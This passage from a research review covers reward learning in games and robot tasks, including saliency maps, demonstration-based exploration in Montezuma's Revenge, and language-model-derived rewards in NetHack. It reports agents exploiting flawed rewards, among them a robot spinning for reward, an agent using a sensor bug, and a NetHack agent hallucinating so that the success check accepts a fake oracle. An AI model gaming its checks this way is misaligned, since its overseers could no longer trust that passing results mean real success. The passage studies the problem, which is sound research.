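Tien and colleagues calculated the learned reward of two agents to find out whether the reward or the agent was at fault. In the reaching task, the agent trained on the learned reward received 45.0, while the agent that reached the target received 3.4. The first agent had maximised its reward successfully, so the reward must have been wrong. The same check would be informative in Hero, where PPO's own policies could serve as the successful agent.

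The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, which had few examples at the speeds the spinning robot reached. The network had learned to give a folded arm less reward than a successful reach, but it gave a folded, spinning arm more reward than either.

In the feeding task, the network used a relevant feature in the wrong way. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the network could reward the spoon for moving from front to back instead of for getting closer to the mouth. These are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the trained robot carried on past it and behind the patient's head. Recordings of a spoon behind the head would have corrected this. Directing the network's attention to the spoon and the mouth would not have, because it was already using the distance between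 them.

Hiding information from the reward network did even more damage. When the network could not observe the food, success in the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same information hidden. This supports the suspicion that T-REX suffered from the patches over Seaquest's oxygen meter and divers and over Hero's power level. If Saran and colleagues kept these patches, a player's glance at the oxygen meter would have directed the network to a blank area.

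In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, far enough from its last contact and without too much force. The reward network received all of these quantities but could not combine them, even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated a successful scratch. Opening a door in Montezuma's Revenge also depends on a combination, since the explorer must have the key and be at the door, and a network cannot learn this just by attending to the door.

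Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from perfect labels, but further from it in the states that the trained agent visited. A high score on new comparisons from the same source as the training data is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur each part of the image in turn and record how much the output changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied this and similar techniques to the networks they had trained on an expert's exact rewards.

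In one small grid, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The saliency maps suggested that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This rule works when there is only one goal, because the agent hides it by standing on it. The researchers confirmed this with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network output almost 1, and when they added a second goal, it output almost 0 even though the agent had reached the first.

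Yet an agent trained on this reward in a grid with two goals did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The network now output roughly 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Both values were wrong, but they still made reaching a goal the best option.

In Seaquest, the network responded most consistently to the score display. The display changes on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the reward, and the network responded to the ball instead. T-REX's reward network could not use the score this way because Brown and colleagues covered it.

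Michaud and colleagues then hid the Seaquest score, the learned reward's most important feature, while a new agent trained on that reward. The reward became much noisier but not useless, as the agent's result fell only from 712 to 540. The result of an agent trained on the true reward fell proportionally more, from 1,746 to 934, so hiding the display evidently affected more than the reward network.

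Saliency maps don't distinguish changes in reward that affect the best policy from changes that don't. Doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but a small change that reverses the order of two states can alter it completely. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before visualising it.

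T-REX's attention maps show that what the reward network responds to is only loosely related to how well the agent plays. In Hero, the network responded to things that matter in the game, including the shape of the maze, but the agent scored nothing. In the Space Invaders scene with the highest predicted reward, the network responded to the barriers but not to the player's ship, yet T-REX did well at the game. Brown and colleagues took the maps as a sign that their networks were learning relevant features. That may also be true in Hero, but the network could still have assigned the wrong rewards to those features.

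### Objects and human explanations

A designer can replace the screen with a list of objects and their positions instead of guiding the network's attention. This rules out shortcuts based on colours or background details, but not those based on the objects themselves. Agents that play Pong often follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that a list of objects doesn't break this correlation, since it includes both.

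*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games. Agents with object-based inputs coped better with changes in a game's appearance, but still relied on shortcuts when its rules changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) warns that converting the screen into objects can also discard information the task requires. In Seaquest, for example, a list of moving objects might leave out the oxygen meter.

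*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for a game with competing aims. Agents that focused on the objects relevant to human players' decisions learned better than ordinary agents in Ms. Pac-Man, but slightly worse in Seaquest. Like the other object-based agents, they trained on the game's score, so the experiment shows that attention can help an agent learn to play but doesn't test whether it improves a learned reward.

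People can also explain their choices. If an annotator always chooses a clip of a robot picking up a large red box over one of it picking up a small blue box, the comparisons fit a preference for either red or size. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the annotator adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents clips. The method then splits each clip's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. The first part has to explain the preference, and in the stricter of two versions the remainder has to be equal for both clips.

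Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the test data break such correlations, and up to twice the performance when agents train on the learned reward in a new task. All the tasks involved robot arms. In Ms. Pac-Man, the stricter version could do harm. If an annotator prefers catching a ghost to eating three dots and gives the ghost as the reason, the method pushes the two options towards equality in everything else, as if the dots were worth nothing. The other version only requires the stated reason to outweigh the rest, which suits a trade-off better, but nobody has tried it on any of these games.

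Explanations and gaze are also limited by what people notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models an annotator whose preference depends on the real difference between two clips multiplied by the attention they give it. Suppose clip A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the annotator easily notices only the difference between B and C. They might prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5%, and B to C 62%. The majority is right for every pair, but with 100 comparisons of each, B wins about 110 times and A 105, so the Bradley-Terry model gives B the higher reward.

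## Demonstrations used as a route: checkpoints and restarts in Montezuma's Revenge

An agent with a perfect reward for Montezuma's Revenge would still have to find the first key. Some researchers therefore treat exploration as the main problem and use a demonstration as a route to the points instead of inferring the player's aims from it. Their agents have scored tens of thousands of points, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' agent averaged 3,000 with a learned reward. But most of the demonstration-based agents trained on the true score, so their results show only that an agent can reach such scores.

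### Why random play fails

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play in the game earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The route to the key has five stages, from the first ladder to the climb after the skull, and the chance of completing the route is the product of the chances of completing each stage. If a random player completed each stage one time in ten (an invented figure), it would complete the route once in 100,000 attempts.

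Salimans and Chen use a toy game, the blind cliff walk, to show how the number of steps needed to find a reward grows with its distance from the start. The player moves along a row of N states, and only the last one gives a reward. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other sends the player over the cliff and back to the start. A random player needs about 2^N steps to reach the reward, or about a million if N is 20.

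With a recording of one successful walk, a program can learn the game backwards. It first starts the player one step from the end, where a single correct action earns the reward, then two steps from the end, and so on. Each of the N states takes about N steps to learn, so the total is about N², or 400 if N is 20. In experiments, the number of training steps grew exponentially with N when every game began at the first state, and quadratically when games began at states from the recording.

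### A reward for following a video

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, trained agents that did not need the score, rewarding them instead for following a video of someone playing the game. Such videos do not show the player's joystick movements or the reward at each step, and their picture differs from the emulator's in size and colour.

To compare the agent's screen with a video, the researchers needed a description of the picture that ignores these differences. They trained a neural network to produce one, using three videos of each game and two tasks. In the first task, the network predicts how far apart in time two frames from the same video are. In the second, it predicts the time between a frame and a snippet of sound. Atari games often make a sound when the player jumps or picks something up, so the second task helps the network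 recognise these events.

The researchers then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of a single video, or about one per second of play. The agent's reward at each step is

r = 0.5 if φ(agent) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ is the list of numbers the network uses to describe a screen, scaled so that the dot product of two identical descriptions is 1. After the agent collects a checkpoint, the next one it collects must be one of the following two.

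This ordering avoids two problems with the learned rewards in earlier experiments. An explorer who stands on the top rung of a ladder collects the checkpoint there once and then earns nothing until he moves on. The order also separates the trip to the key from the trip back, which a reward network with only four frames of input may fail to distinguish.

With the checkpoint reward alone, the best agents averaged 37,233 points in Montezuma's Revenge, 98,213 in Private Eye and 54,912 in Pitfall!, another hard-exploration game. Each average covers 200 games that began with a random wait of 1 to 30 steps. The same learning algorithm without checkpoints scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, even though it trained on the true score. When the researchers compared raw pixels instead of the network's descriptions, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress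 in the other two games.

An agent can therefore score well in these games using a reward with no information about points, as long as the points lie along the route. But the route has to come from a strong player. All four videos of Private Eye that Aytar and colleagues collected end with more than 101,000 points, and the agent reached about 97% of that. For Montezuma's Revenge, they trained three agents, each on a different video. All three cleared the first level, but one scored more than the others.

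The checkpoint reward also gives the agent no reason to pick up a jewel that the player missed. Adding the true score to the reward raised the average in Montezuma's Revenge by about 21,000 points, to 58,175. In Private Eye, where the players had collected nearly everything, it made almost no difference.

### Starting beside the key

Salimans and Chen used the backward method from the cliff walk on Montezuma's Revenge. They recorded about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points.

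Training starts near the end of this recording. The program restores a saved state in 1,024 copies of the game, and the agent plays on from there, learning from the true score with PPO. Once at least 20% of the attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the program moves the starting point a little earlier. In the first room, the agent begins in front of the key and needs only one jump to reach it. Later it begins halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. By the time it starts from the beginning of the game, it has practised everything that follows.

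The trained agent scored 74,500 points. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. Because it trained on the score, it could leave the route whenever doing so earned more points.

This score comes from a single training run of about 50 billion frames, equivalent to 26 years of continuous play, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The score also depends on the game behaving predictably. A common robustness test uses sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action with 25% probability at every frame. Under this condition, the agent's average score fell to 10,000 points.

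The method failed in two other games, Pitfall! and Gravitar, where Salimans and Chen could not find settings that let the agent work its way back through the whole recording. An agent that starts earlier never reaches exactly the states it practised from, so it has to recognise similar ones, and this worked much less well in these games. Salimans and Chen suspect that the images are harder to interpret, since they found both games difficult to play themselves at the agent's low resolution.

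In this method, the true score both rewards the agent and determines when the starting point moves. A learned reward could do both, but an error in it would then affect both what the agent learns and when the starting point moves. If the learned reward overrated the top of the ladder, an agent that stayed there would count as successful, and the program would move the starting point before the agent had learned to take the key.

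### Demonstrations in the agent's memory

Both the checkpoints and the backward method work best when every game starts the same way. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D3, an agent designed for tasks that change each time. R2D3 keeps demonstrations and its own experience in separate memories. For each example in a training batch, it draws from the demonstrations with a fixed probability, called the demo ratio, and otherwise from its own experience. Its value network has a recurrent layer, which lets it use information from earlier in the game. All rewards, including those in the demonstrations, are the true ones.

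The researchers tested R2D3 on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world. In one, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and take the apple behind it. The rooms, colours and positions of objects vary from game to game, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating a recorded sequence of actions. With 100 demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks. The same agent without demonstrations, a version without the recurrent layer, and an agent that only imitated the demonstrations all learned none.

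A small demo ratio worked best. The demonstrations seem to help mainly by steering the agent's own exploration. In a task that required pushing a block onto a sensor, the agent with demonstrations often moved blocks long before it could solve the task reliably, while the agent without them wandered the room at random.

Ibarz and colleagues' agent also kept demonstrations in its memory, but it used learned rewards, so errors in those rewards could steer its exploration away from scoring points. Gulcehre and colleagues did not test R2D3 on Atari games, so their results do not show how it would perform in Montezuma's Revenge.

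Even a true reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour. In a task where the agent was meant to stack two blocks to keep a door open, R2D3 found a bug that kept the sensor active after the block was removed. None of the demonstrators had used this trick.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore finds a route without a human demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced the method in *Go-Explore* (2019) and improved it in *First return, then explore* (2020). They argue that ordinary exploration fails because the agent forgets how to get back to promising places, and because the random actions it takes to explore often kill it on the way there.

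Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each frame to a coarse grey picture and treats all frames that give the same picture as one cell. For each cell, it stores the emulator's state and the best known sequence of actions that leads there. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those it has rarely explored. The weight of a cell is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it, so a cell with 99 visits gets a tenth of the weight of a new one.
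2. Restore the emulator to the stored state.
3. Take 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action each time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and update known ones if the new path scores more points or is shorter.

This search yields sequences of actions that work only if the game runs exactly as before. The researchers then used the best sequences from ten searches as demonstrations for a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method. They trained the agent with sticky actions, so it had to cope with small disturbances. This version also worked in Gravitar and Pitfall!, with average scores above those of human players.

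The next table compares the scores. In the rows marked "with game knowledge", the researchers defined the cells by the explorer's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys he was holding.

| Method | Reward used in training | Test condition | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytar and colleagues | Checkpoints | Random wait | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
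| Aytar and colleagues | Checkpoints and true score | Random wait | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
| Salimans and Chen | True score | Almost no randomness | 74,500 | Training failed | – |
| Salimans and Chen | True score | Sticky actions | 10,000 | – | – |
| Go-Explore | True score | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Go-Explore, with game knowledge | True score | Sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | – |
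| Go-Explore, with game knowledge but no restored states | True score and route rewards | Sticky actions | 97,728 | 20,093 | – |
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 | 69,571 |

The test conditions make some of these comparisons unfair. Aytar and colleagues' agents faced only a random wait at the start, which is easier than sticky actions. Go-Explore's search without game knowledge used 2 billion frames, and its second phase used another 10 billion.

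Go-Explore uses the true score to choose between paths to the same cell, to select its demonstrations and to train the final agent. But it can discover new cells without earning points, because a new picture counts as a new cell, so much of the search could run without a score. A person would then have to judge which discovered paths are worth learning, and comparisons could help with that.

In a simulated robot task, Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore's search with an agent that received a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells. The robot had to put an object on a shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. After 1 billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed, the agent with the bonus had found only a fraction of the cells and never earned the reward. Both methods used the same cells, so the difference came from how they explored. If the same holds in Atari,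 adding a bonus to a learned reward may not be enough to get an agent through Montezuma's Revenge.

### Splitting the first room into events

*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) uses a demonstration to identify which events matter. The program analyzes one successful exit from the first room to find which contacts between objects come just before a change. It learns that touching the key makes the door openable and that touching the openable door leads to success. During practice, the program adds that touching the skull or falling causes failure, and it discards any rule whose expected effect does not appear.

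The agent then pursues one event at a time. It learns a separate policy for each kind of event, using simple Q-learning, and rewards itself for reducing the distance to its current target, with a bonus of 100 on arrival. It measures the distance along platforms, ladders and the rope, because the straight line to the key leads over a ledge. Moving away subtracts as much reward as moving closer adds, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by pacing back and forth as the detective did in Private Eye.

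After about 25 million actions, the agent left the room without losing a life in about 90% of attempts. It received no points, only a signal of success or failure at the end. Torrey compares this with an earlier system that used deep learning and abstract states designed by hand. Under the same one-life condition, that system's average score peaked at about 300 of the 400 points available for taking the key and leaving the room. She suggests that breaking up the task effectively may matter more than using a sophisticated learning algorithm.

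The comparison supports her only weakly, because it involves two systems, a single room and different measures of success. Another of her experiments shows more directly how much the description of the task matters. Normally an agent chooses a new action every four frames, even while the explorer is mid-air and can't change course. When Torrey made each action last until the explorer landed, the agent did equally well with about 2% of the training time.

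Her method also did well in a version of the Ms. Pac-Man task that counted each edible ghost eaten as a success and contact with a dangerous ghost as a failure. The agents ate about 8 of a possible 16 ghosts per attempt and averaged about 5,600 points on the first level. But Torrey gave the agents much of the information that is hard to learn from the screen. Her program identified the objects by their colours, and she divided each maze into regions by hand.

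### Restarts with a learned reward

Restarts are useful in inverse reinforcement learning for a separate reason. Many of its algorithms, including the adversarial method that Tucker and colleagues used, alternate between updating the reward and training the policy. In each round of training, the agent must explore from scratch, even though the demonstrations already show where a good player goes.

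False rewards make this search harder. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a branching tree in which the expert always turns left. The learned reward may be 1 at both the expert's endpoint and another random endpoint. An agent that tries to find every reward has to search the whole tree, even though it could match the expert without finding the false reward. A tree 20 levels deep has about a million endpoints.

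Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this search by starting the learner in states that the expert visited. In one of their algorithms, each attempt has four steps:

1. Pick a random moment from the expert's play and put the learner in the state the expert was in.
2. Take one random action.
3. Follow the current policy until the end of the game.
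4. Add up the learned rewards from that moment on, as an estimate of how good the action was.

The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. The reward changes too, so that it again separates the expert's play from the learner's.

The learner never has to discover how to reach a useful state. It only has to work out which action is best there, given how it will play afterwards. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the usual approach needs a number of steps that grows as A^T, where A is the number of actions and T the length of the game. With restarts, the number of steps in each round grows as

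T³A² / ε²,

times a logarithmic factor, where ε is the error they are willing to accept. For 18 actions and a game of 100 steps, A^T is about 10^125, while T³A² is about 324 million. Reducing the error to a tenth multiplies the second figure by 100, but still leaves it far below the first.

A learner that always restarts from the expert's states may not know what to do after a mistake. If it makes a mistake early in a real game, it can play badly until the end, so its total loss can grow with the square of the game's length. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which restarts the learner in an expert state with probability α and otherwise lets it play from the beginning.

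Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking or running robots and on two versions of a task where a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. In four of the five environments, FILTER found good policies much faster than the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning without restarts. They believed its results in both versions of the maze were the best so far for any method given no reward information. Restarting every time (α = 1) worked best in the mazes, while restarting half the time worked better for the other robots. They suspect that restarts help more in a maze because exploration is harder there.

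Before this training, every maze agent except the pure imitator had been briefly trained to copy the demonstrations, and all of them had the goal's location. The agents with and without restarts shared these advantages, so the comparison between them is still fair. But unlike Montezuma's Revenge, the maze has no keys, skulls or jumps, and the agent does not have to learn from images.

Two papers look for similar savings without restarting the environment. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) puts the expert's transitions into the learner's memory, much as R2D3 does, but with a learned reward. It also uses the expert's next action to improve the value estimates for the states the expert visited. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding the expert's data to the memory brought agents to 90% of the expert's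 performance in 0.7 to 1.5 million steps on four simulated robot tasks. It also argues that the learner should compete only with policies that visit similar states to the expert.

Restarts and expert data in the memory would not correct a frozen reward that is wrong, but restarts could help show why an agent failed. One could place the T-REX agent right in front of the first key in Montezuma's Revenge and train it from there on the learned reward. If it learned to take the key, the reward would be good enough at that point, and one could move the start back to see where the agent begins to fail. If it learned to stand still or walk away, the reward would be wrong, because reaching the key from there takes only one jump.

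### What restarts require

Restarting a game partway through requires restoring its full state, including the positions and movements of off-screen enemies. An Atari emulator can save and reload this state at any time, but a video does not contain all of it, so the backward method cannot start from YouTube recordings. Outside a simulator, restarts are usually impossible. Swamy and colleagues say their approach depends on being able to put the learner in any chosen state, and that it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

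An agent can instead learn to play its way back to a place. In another version of Go-Explore, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each successive cell it reaches along a stored path, and 3 for reaching the last one. These rewards resemble Aytar and colleagues' checkpoints, but the path comes from the agent's own exploration. Once it arrives, the agent explores by taking random actions or heading for other cells. This version scored 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge without restoring states, although it used knowledge of the game. Exploring with the trained policy also found about four times as many cells as taking random actions.

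### Hard-exploration Atari in 2025 and 2026

Agents given the true score passed the average human in these games years ago. Ecoffet and colleagues reported in 2020 that Go-Explore, tested with sticky actions, did so in all 11 games they had chosen as especially difficult. More recent work, such as *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), has made the search more efficient.

There is much less evidence for agents that learn without the score. Ni et al. (2025) and Nabail et al. (2026) tested their exploration methods for preference learning on simulated robot arms. The 2018 checkpoint agents succeeded in Montezuma's Revenge without the score, but they had a video of a strong player to follow from start to finish. Their success does not show that an agent without a demonstration could learn from comparisons which rooms are worth reaching.

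## NetHack: rewards learned from a language model's comparisons

The agents that followed a video were guided by a strong player's example. A language model can give similar guidance if its training text covers a game well enough for it to identify promising events. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) learned a reward from a language model's comparisons of events in NetHack. An agent trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score.

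NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player descends through many levels to find an amulet. The dungeon is different in every game, so an agent can't memorise a route. The player sees only part of each level and has to explore, fight, eat and manage equipment, and death is permanent. Winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. The player scores points fairly often, for killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, but a player who acts at random will almost never reach a particular place deep in the dungeon. Motif learns from the short messages, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", that the game prints on 10% to 20% of screens.

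### From messages to a reward

For Motif, Klissarov and colleagues first trained ten agents on the game's score for a billion steps each and recorded 100 games from each after every 100 million steps, for a total of about 10,000 games. They then drew 500,000 pairs of observations from these games.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, then compared the messages in each pair without seeing the screens. Its instructions were to prefer play that raises the score, such as killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The model first wrote background information about NetHack, then analysed both messages and chose one or neither. In one pair, one message mentioned a staircase and a helmet, and the other read "It's solid stone." The model chose the message with the staircase because stairs can lead deeper into the dungeon.

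A small network then learned a reward for each message, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison is between two single moments, which avoids the problem in Atari, where the network had to infer which of a clip's 25 steps made it better.

Before giving the reward to an agent, the researchers changed it to

r / N³ if r ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here r is the network's output after rescaling, N counts how often the same message has appeared in the current game, and ε is the median output, so messages that score below the median earn nothing. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even endless repetition would earn a total of only about 1.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an agent with a frozen reward model could stand on a ladder and collect the same reward at every step.

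Finally, a new agent trains with PPO, either on this reward alone or on a weighted sum of it and the game's own reward. The reward model stays frozen.

### Results with and without the game's reward

The agent trained on both rewards scored the most points, followed by the one trained only on the learned reward. The agent trained only on the score came last. Its reward was correct by definition, so its problem must have been learning from that reward. It hurried down the stairs to collect points and met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent with only the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent with both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper, but died sooner.

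The learned reward also discouraged the agent from killing the pet it starts with, a habit most players would dislike. Killing the pet earns points, and the agent trained on the score did so in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on the learned reward did so in 33.4% of games, though this figure varied widely between runs.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried four tasks that give a single reward of 50 on success. Three of them require reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. They compared Motif with an agent trained on the task's reward alone and another that also used Random Network Distillation (RND), a standard exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations. On the third-level and fourth-level tasks, both comparison agents failed completely, while Motif made significant progress even without the task's reward. On the easier second-level task, Motif learned faster, but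 RND ended with a higher success rate.

The fourth task is to find the oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. Nobody had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With both rewards, Motif's agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

### The hallucinated oracle

This agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, instead of looking for the oracle. It killed the mould, ate the corpse and approached another monster without attacking it. While the player hallucinates, monsters look like other characters. If the agent survived long enough, one of them eventually looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

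The error was in the task's own reward, and the learned reward only helped the agent exploit it. An agent has to survive thousands of turns before it can use the trick, and the learned reward had taught it to survive. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward alone led to the trick. But the agent trained only on the task's reward never found the oracle by any means, so it may have failed to cheat just because it lacked the skill.

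A small change to the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers reworded the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When the task was to maximise the score, the same rewording made no significant difference.

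The researchers also changed the task so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still solved it with both rewards, but less often.

### Are cheap labels the reason?

Several differences from the Atari experiments could explain why Motif did so well. The most obvious is that Motif used 500,000 comparisons, about 74 times as many as Ibarz and colleagues did. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need about 667 hours to label that many.

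Klissarov and colleagues tested how much data Motif needs by removing pairs from the highest-scoring games, or from both the highest- and lowest-scoring games. Performance fell only slightly until about 100,000 pairs were left, and collapsed when only a few tens of thousands remained. The smallest sets also covered a narrower range of play, so the lack of variety may have hurt performance as much as the lack of labels.

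A later experiment suggests that far fewer labels can be enough. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, which labels messages while the agent trains. In one version, the language model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and a network learns to predict these labels. The model labelled about 810,000 messages in a typical run. When the researchers threw away 99% of the labels, which would leave roughly 8,000, the agent did about as well. Ibarz and colleagues had 6,800 comparisons, so the number of labels alone is unlikely to explain Motif's success.

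The labels contain more information than most of those in Montezuma's Revenge, where nearly every pair of clips is a tie. If 85% of NetHack's screens have no message, 72% of random pairs would have no message on either screen. But only 5% to 10% of Motif's pairs had identical messages, so most of the pairs must have come from screens with messages.

### Does the model need to know the game?

Llama 2 could describe NetHack's rules and aims accurately, whereas an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described it as a first-person shooter. Larger versions of Llama 2 also produced better rewards. On the third-level task, agents succeeded more often with the 70-billion-parameter version than with the 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions, and on the oracle task the largest version was much more reliable. Motif performed well without hints about good play in the prompt, but adding one sentence of hints helped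 considerably.

As a control, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a reward of 1, without using the language model. The agent trained on this reward made no meaningful progress on the oracle task, so in that task at least, rewarding messages was not enough without some judgement of what they meant.

However, this judgement can be quite crude and still work. Zheng and colleagues tested a reward that converts the words in each message into lists of numbers reflecting their usual meaning, adds these up, and measures how similar the result is to a description of the goal. With the same reduction for repeated messages, it matched or came close to Motif on the tasks they tried. A message about killing a monster resembles a goal that mentions killing monsters, and this similarity is often enough to guide the agent early in NetHack.

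The word-based method failed when the goal contained a "not". Zheng and colleagues trained one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goals share most of their words, and with the word-based method the agents behaved almost identically. With the language model's labels, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

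Knowledge from text can also mislead a model when a game breaks the usual rules. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, changed the meaning of the colours in the word game Wordle. In the ordinary game, the reward learned from a language model matched the value of near-optimal play almost perfectly. With the new colours, the model's feedback barely reflected good play. A game that little has been written about could cause the same problem, whereas players have been writing about NetHack for decades.

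### What the messages contribute

Motif's reward network takes only the on-screen message as input, so it doesn't have to recognise a key among thousands of pixels or distinguish a near miss from a catch. The game's programmers have already chosen which events produce a message and described them in words.

Another version of ONI stores the language model's label for each message in a table and gives the agent no learned reward for messages that are not yet in the table. In NetHack, this did nearly as well as the network that predicts labels. Many useful messages, such as the one announcing a hidden passage, appear repeatedly early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, however, the table did much worse, while the network could still predict labels for messages outside its training data.

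ONI's labels also needed to reflect how often each message occurs. In a version that compares pairs of messages, as Motif does, Zheng and colleagues first removed duplicates, which left only about 70,000 messages, and the agent failed to learn. The method worked when they kept the duplicates. They suspect that without them, the comparisons included too few of the most common messages, especially the blank one.

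None of these experiments removes the messages from NetHack and learns the reward from the screen alone. That would be the most informative test for Atari, where a reward network has only the picture to learn from. Still, the messages seem important to Motif's success, since a lookup table and a word-based method both do well with them.

### Rewards that resemble value

Several of the messages with the highest learned rewards were about doors opening and hidden passages. Opening a door may not earn any points, but it often leads to something that does. The model's preferences therefore mix value into the reward. Marklund and colleagues blame the same mistake for the agent getting stuck on the ladder.

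Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested a reward learned from a language model's preferences in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, which helped the agent learn the task in a fraction of the time it needed with a reward only at the goal. In three different domains, they found that learned rewards resembled the values of a well-trained agent more closely than those of a beginner.

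In NetHack, the division by N³ keeps value-like rewards from trapping the agent in endless loops, which happened when Klissarov and colleagues left it out. Llama 2's output favoured picking up armour and weapons, which is useful to a human player, but the agent had no action for using them. It kept attempting something impossible because each attempt brought the same reward. Without the division, the word-based method also had a success rate of zero on all three tasks tested.

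Counting repeated messages is easy in NetHack because they are short texts. In Atari, two frames showing the same event rarely match exactly, so a designer would first have to decide which frames count as the same, as Go-Explore does by grouping similar frames into cells.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues avoided repetition another way. They showed the language model two sequences of observations, instead of two single observations, and told it to prefer the less repetitive sequence. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the reward could depend on what had happened earlier and the model labelled new play during training. With labels made in advance, performance collapsed, much as it had with some of the frozen reward models in Atari.

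### Labelling during training

Motif's recorded games came from ten agents trained on the game's score for ten billion steps in all. The agent Motif later trained could learn without the score, but Motif had already relied on the score to collect varied play. That reliance would be a serious obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained with ordinary PPO would record little beyond the first room.

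ONI removes this requirement by labelling the agent's own play. The agent runs in 480 copies of the game without waiting for the language model, which runs on a separate machine and can label messages from at most 0.04% of the observations. Zheng and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 after finding no significant difference between it and the 70-billion-parameter version.

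After 2 billion steps, the version of ONI that predicts helpful or unhelpful marks matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels. It did worse than Motif on the oracle task, but this result is hard to interpret because agents can still solve the task by hallucinating, and Zheng and colleagues do not report which method their agents used.

Comparing pairs of messages brought no clear advantage over marking single ones. A mark doesn't show how good an event is, so a few gold pieces earn the same reward as a rare treasure. Losing this information may hurt performance in Seaquest, but it made no noticeable difference in these early parts of NetHack. Zheng and colleagues expect comparisons to help more when the messages are more varied.

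### Separate rewards for separate skills

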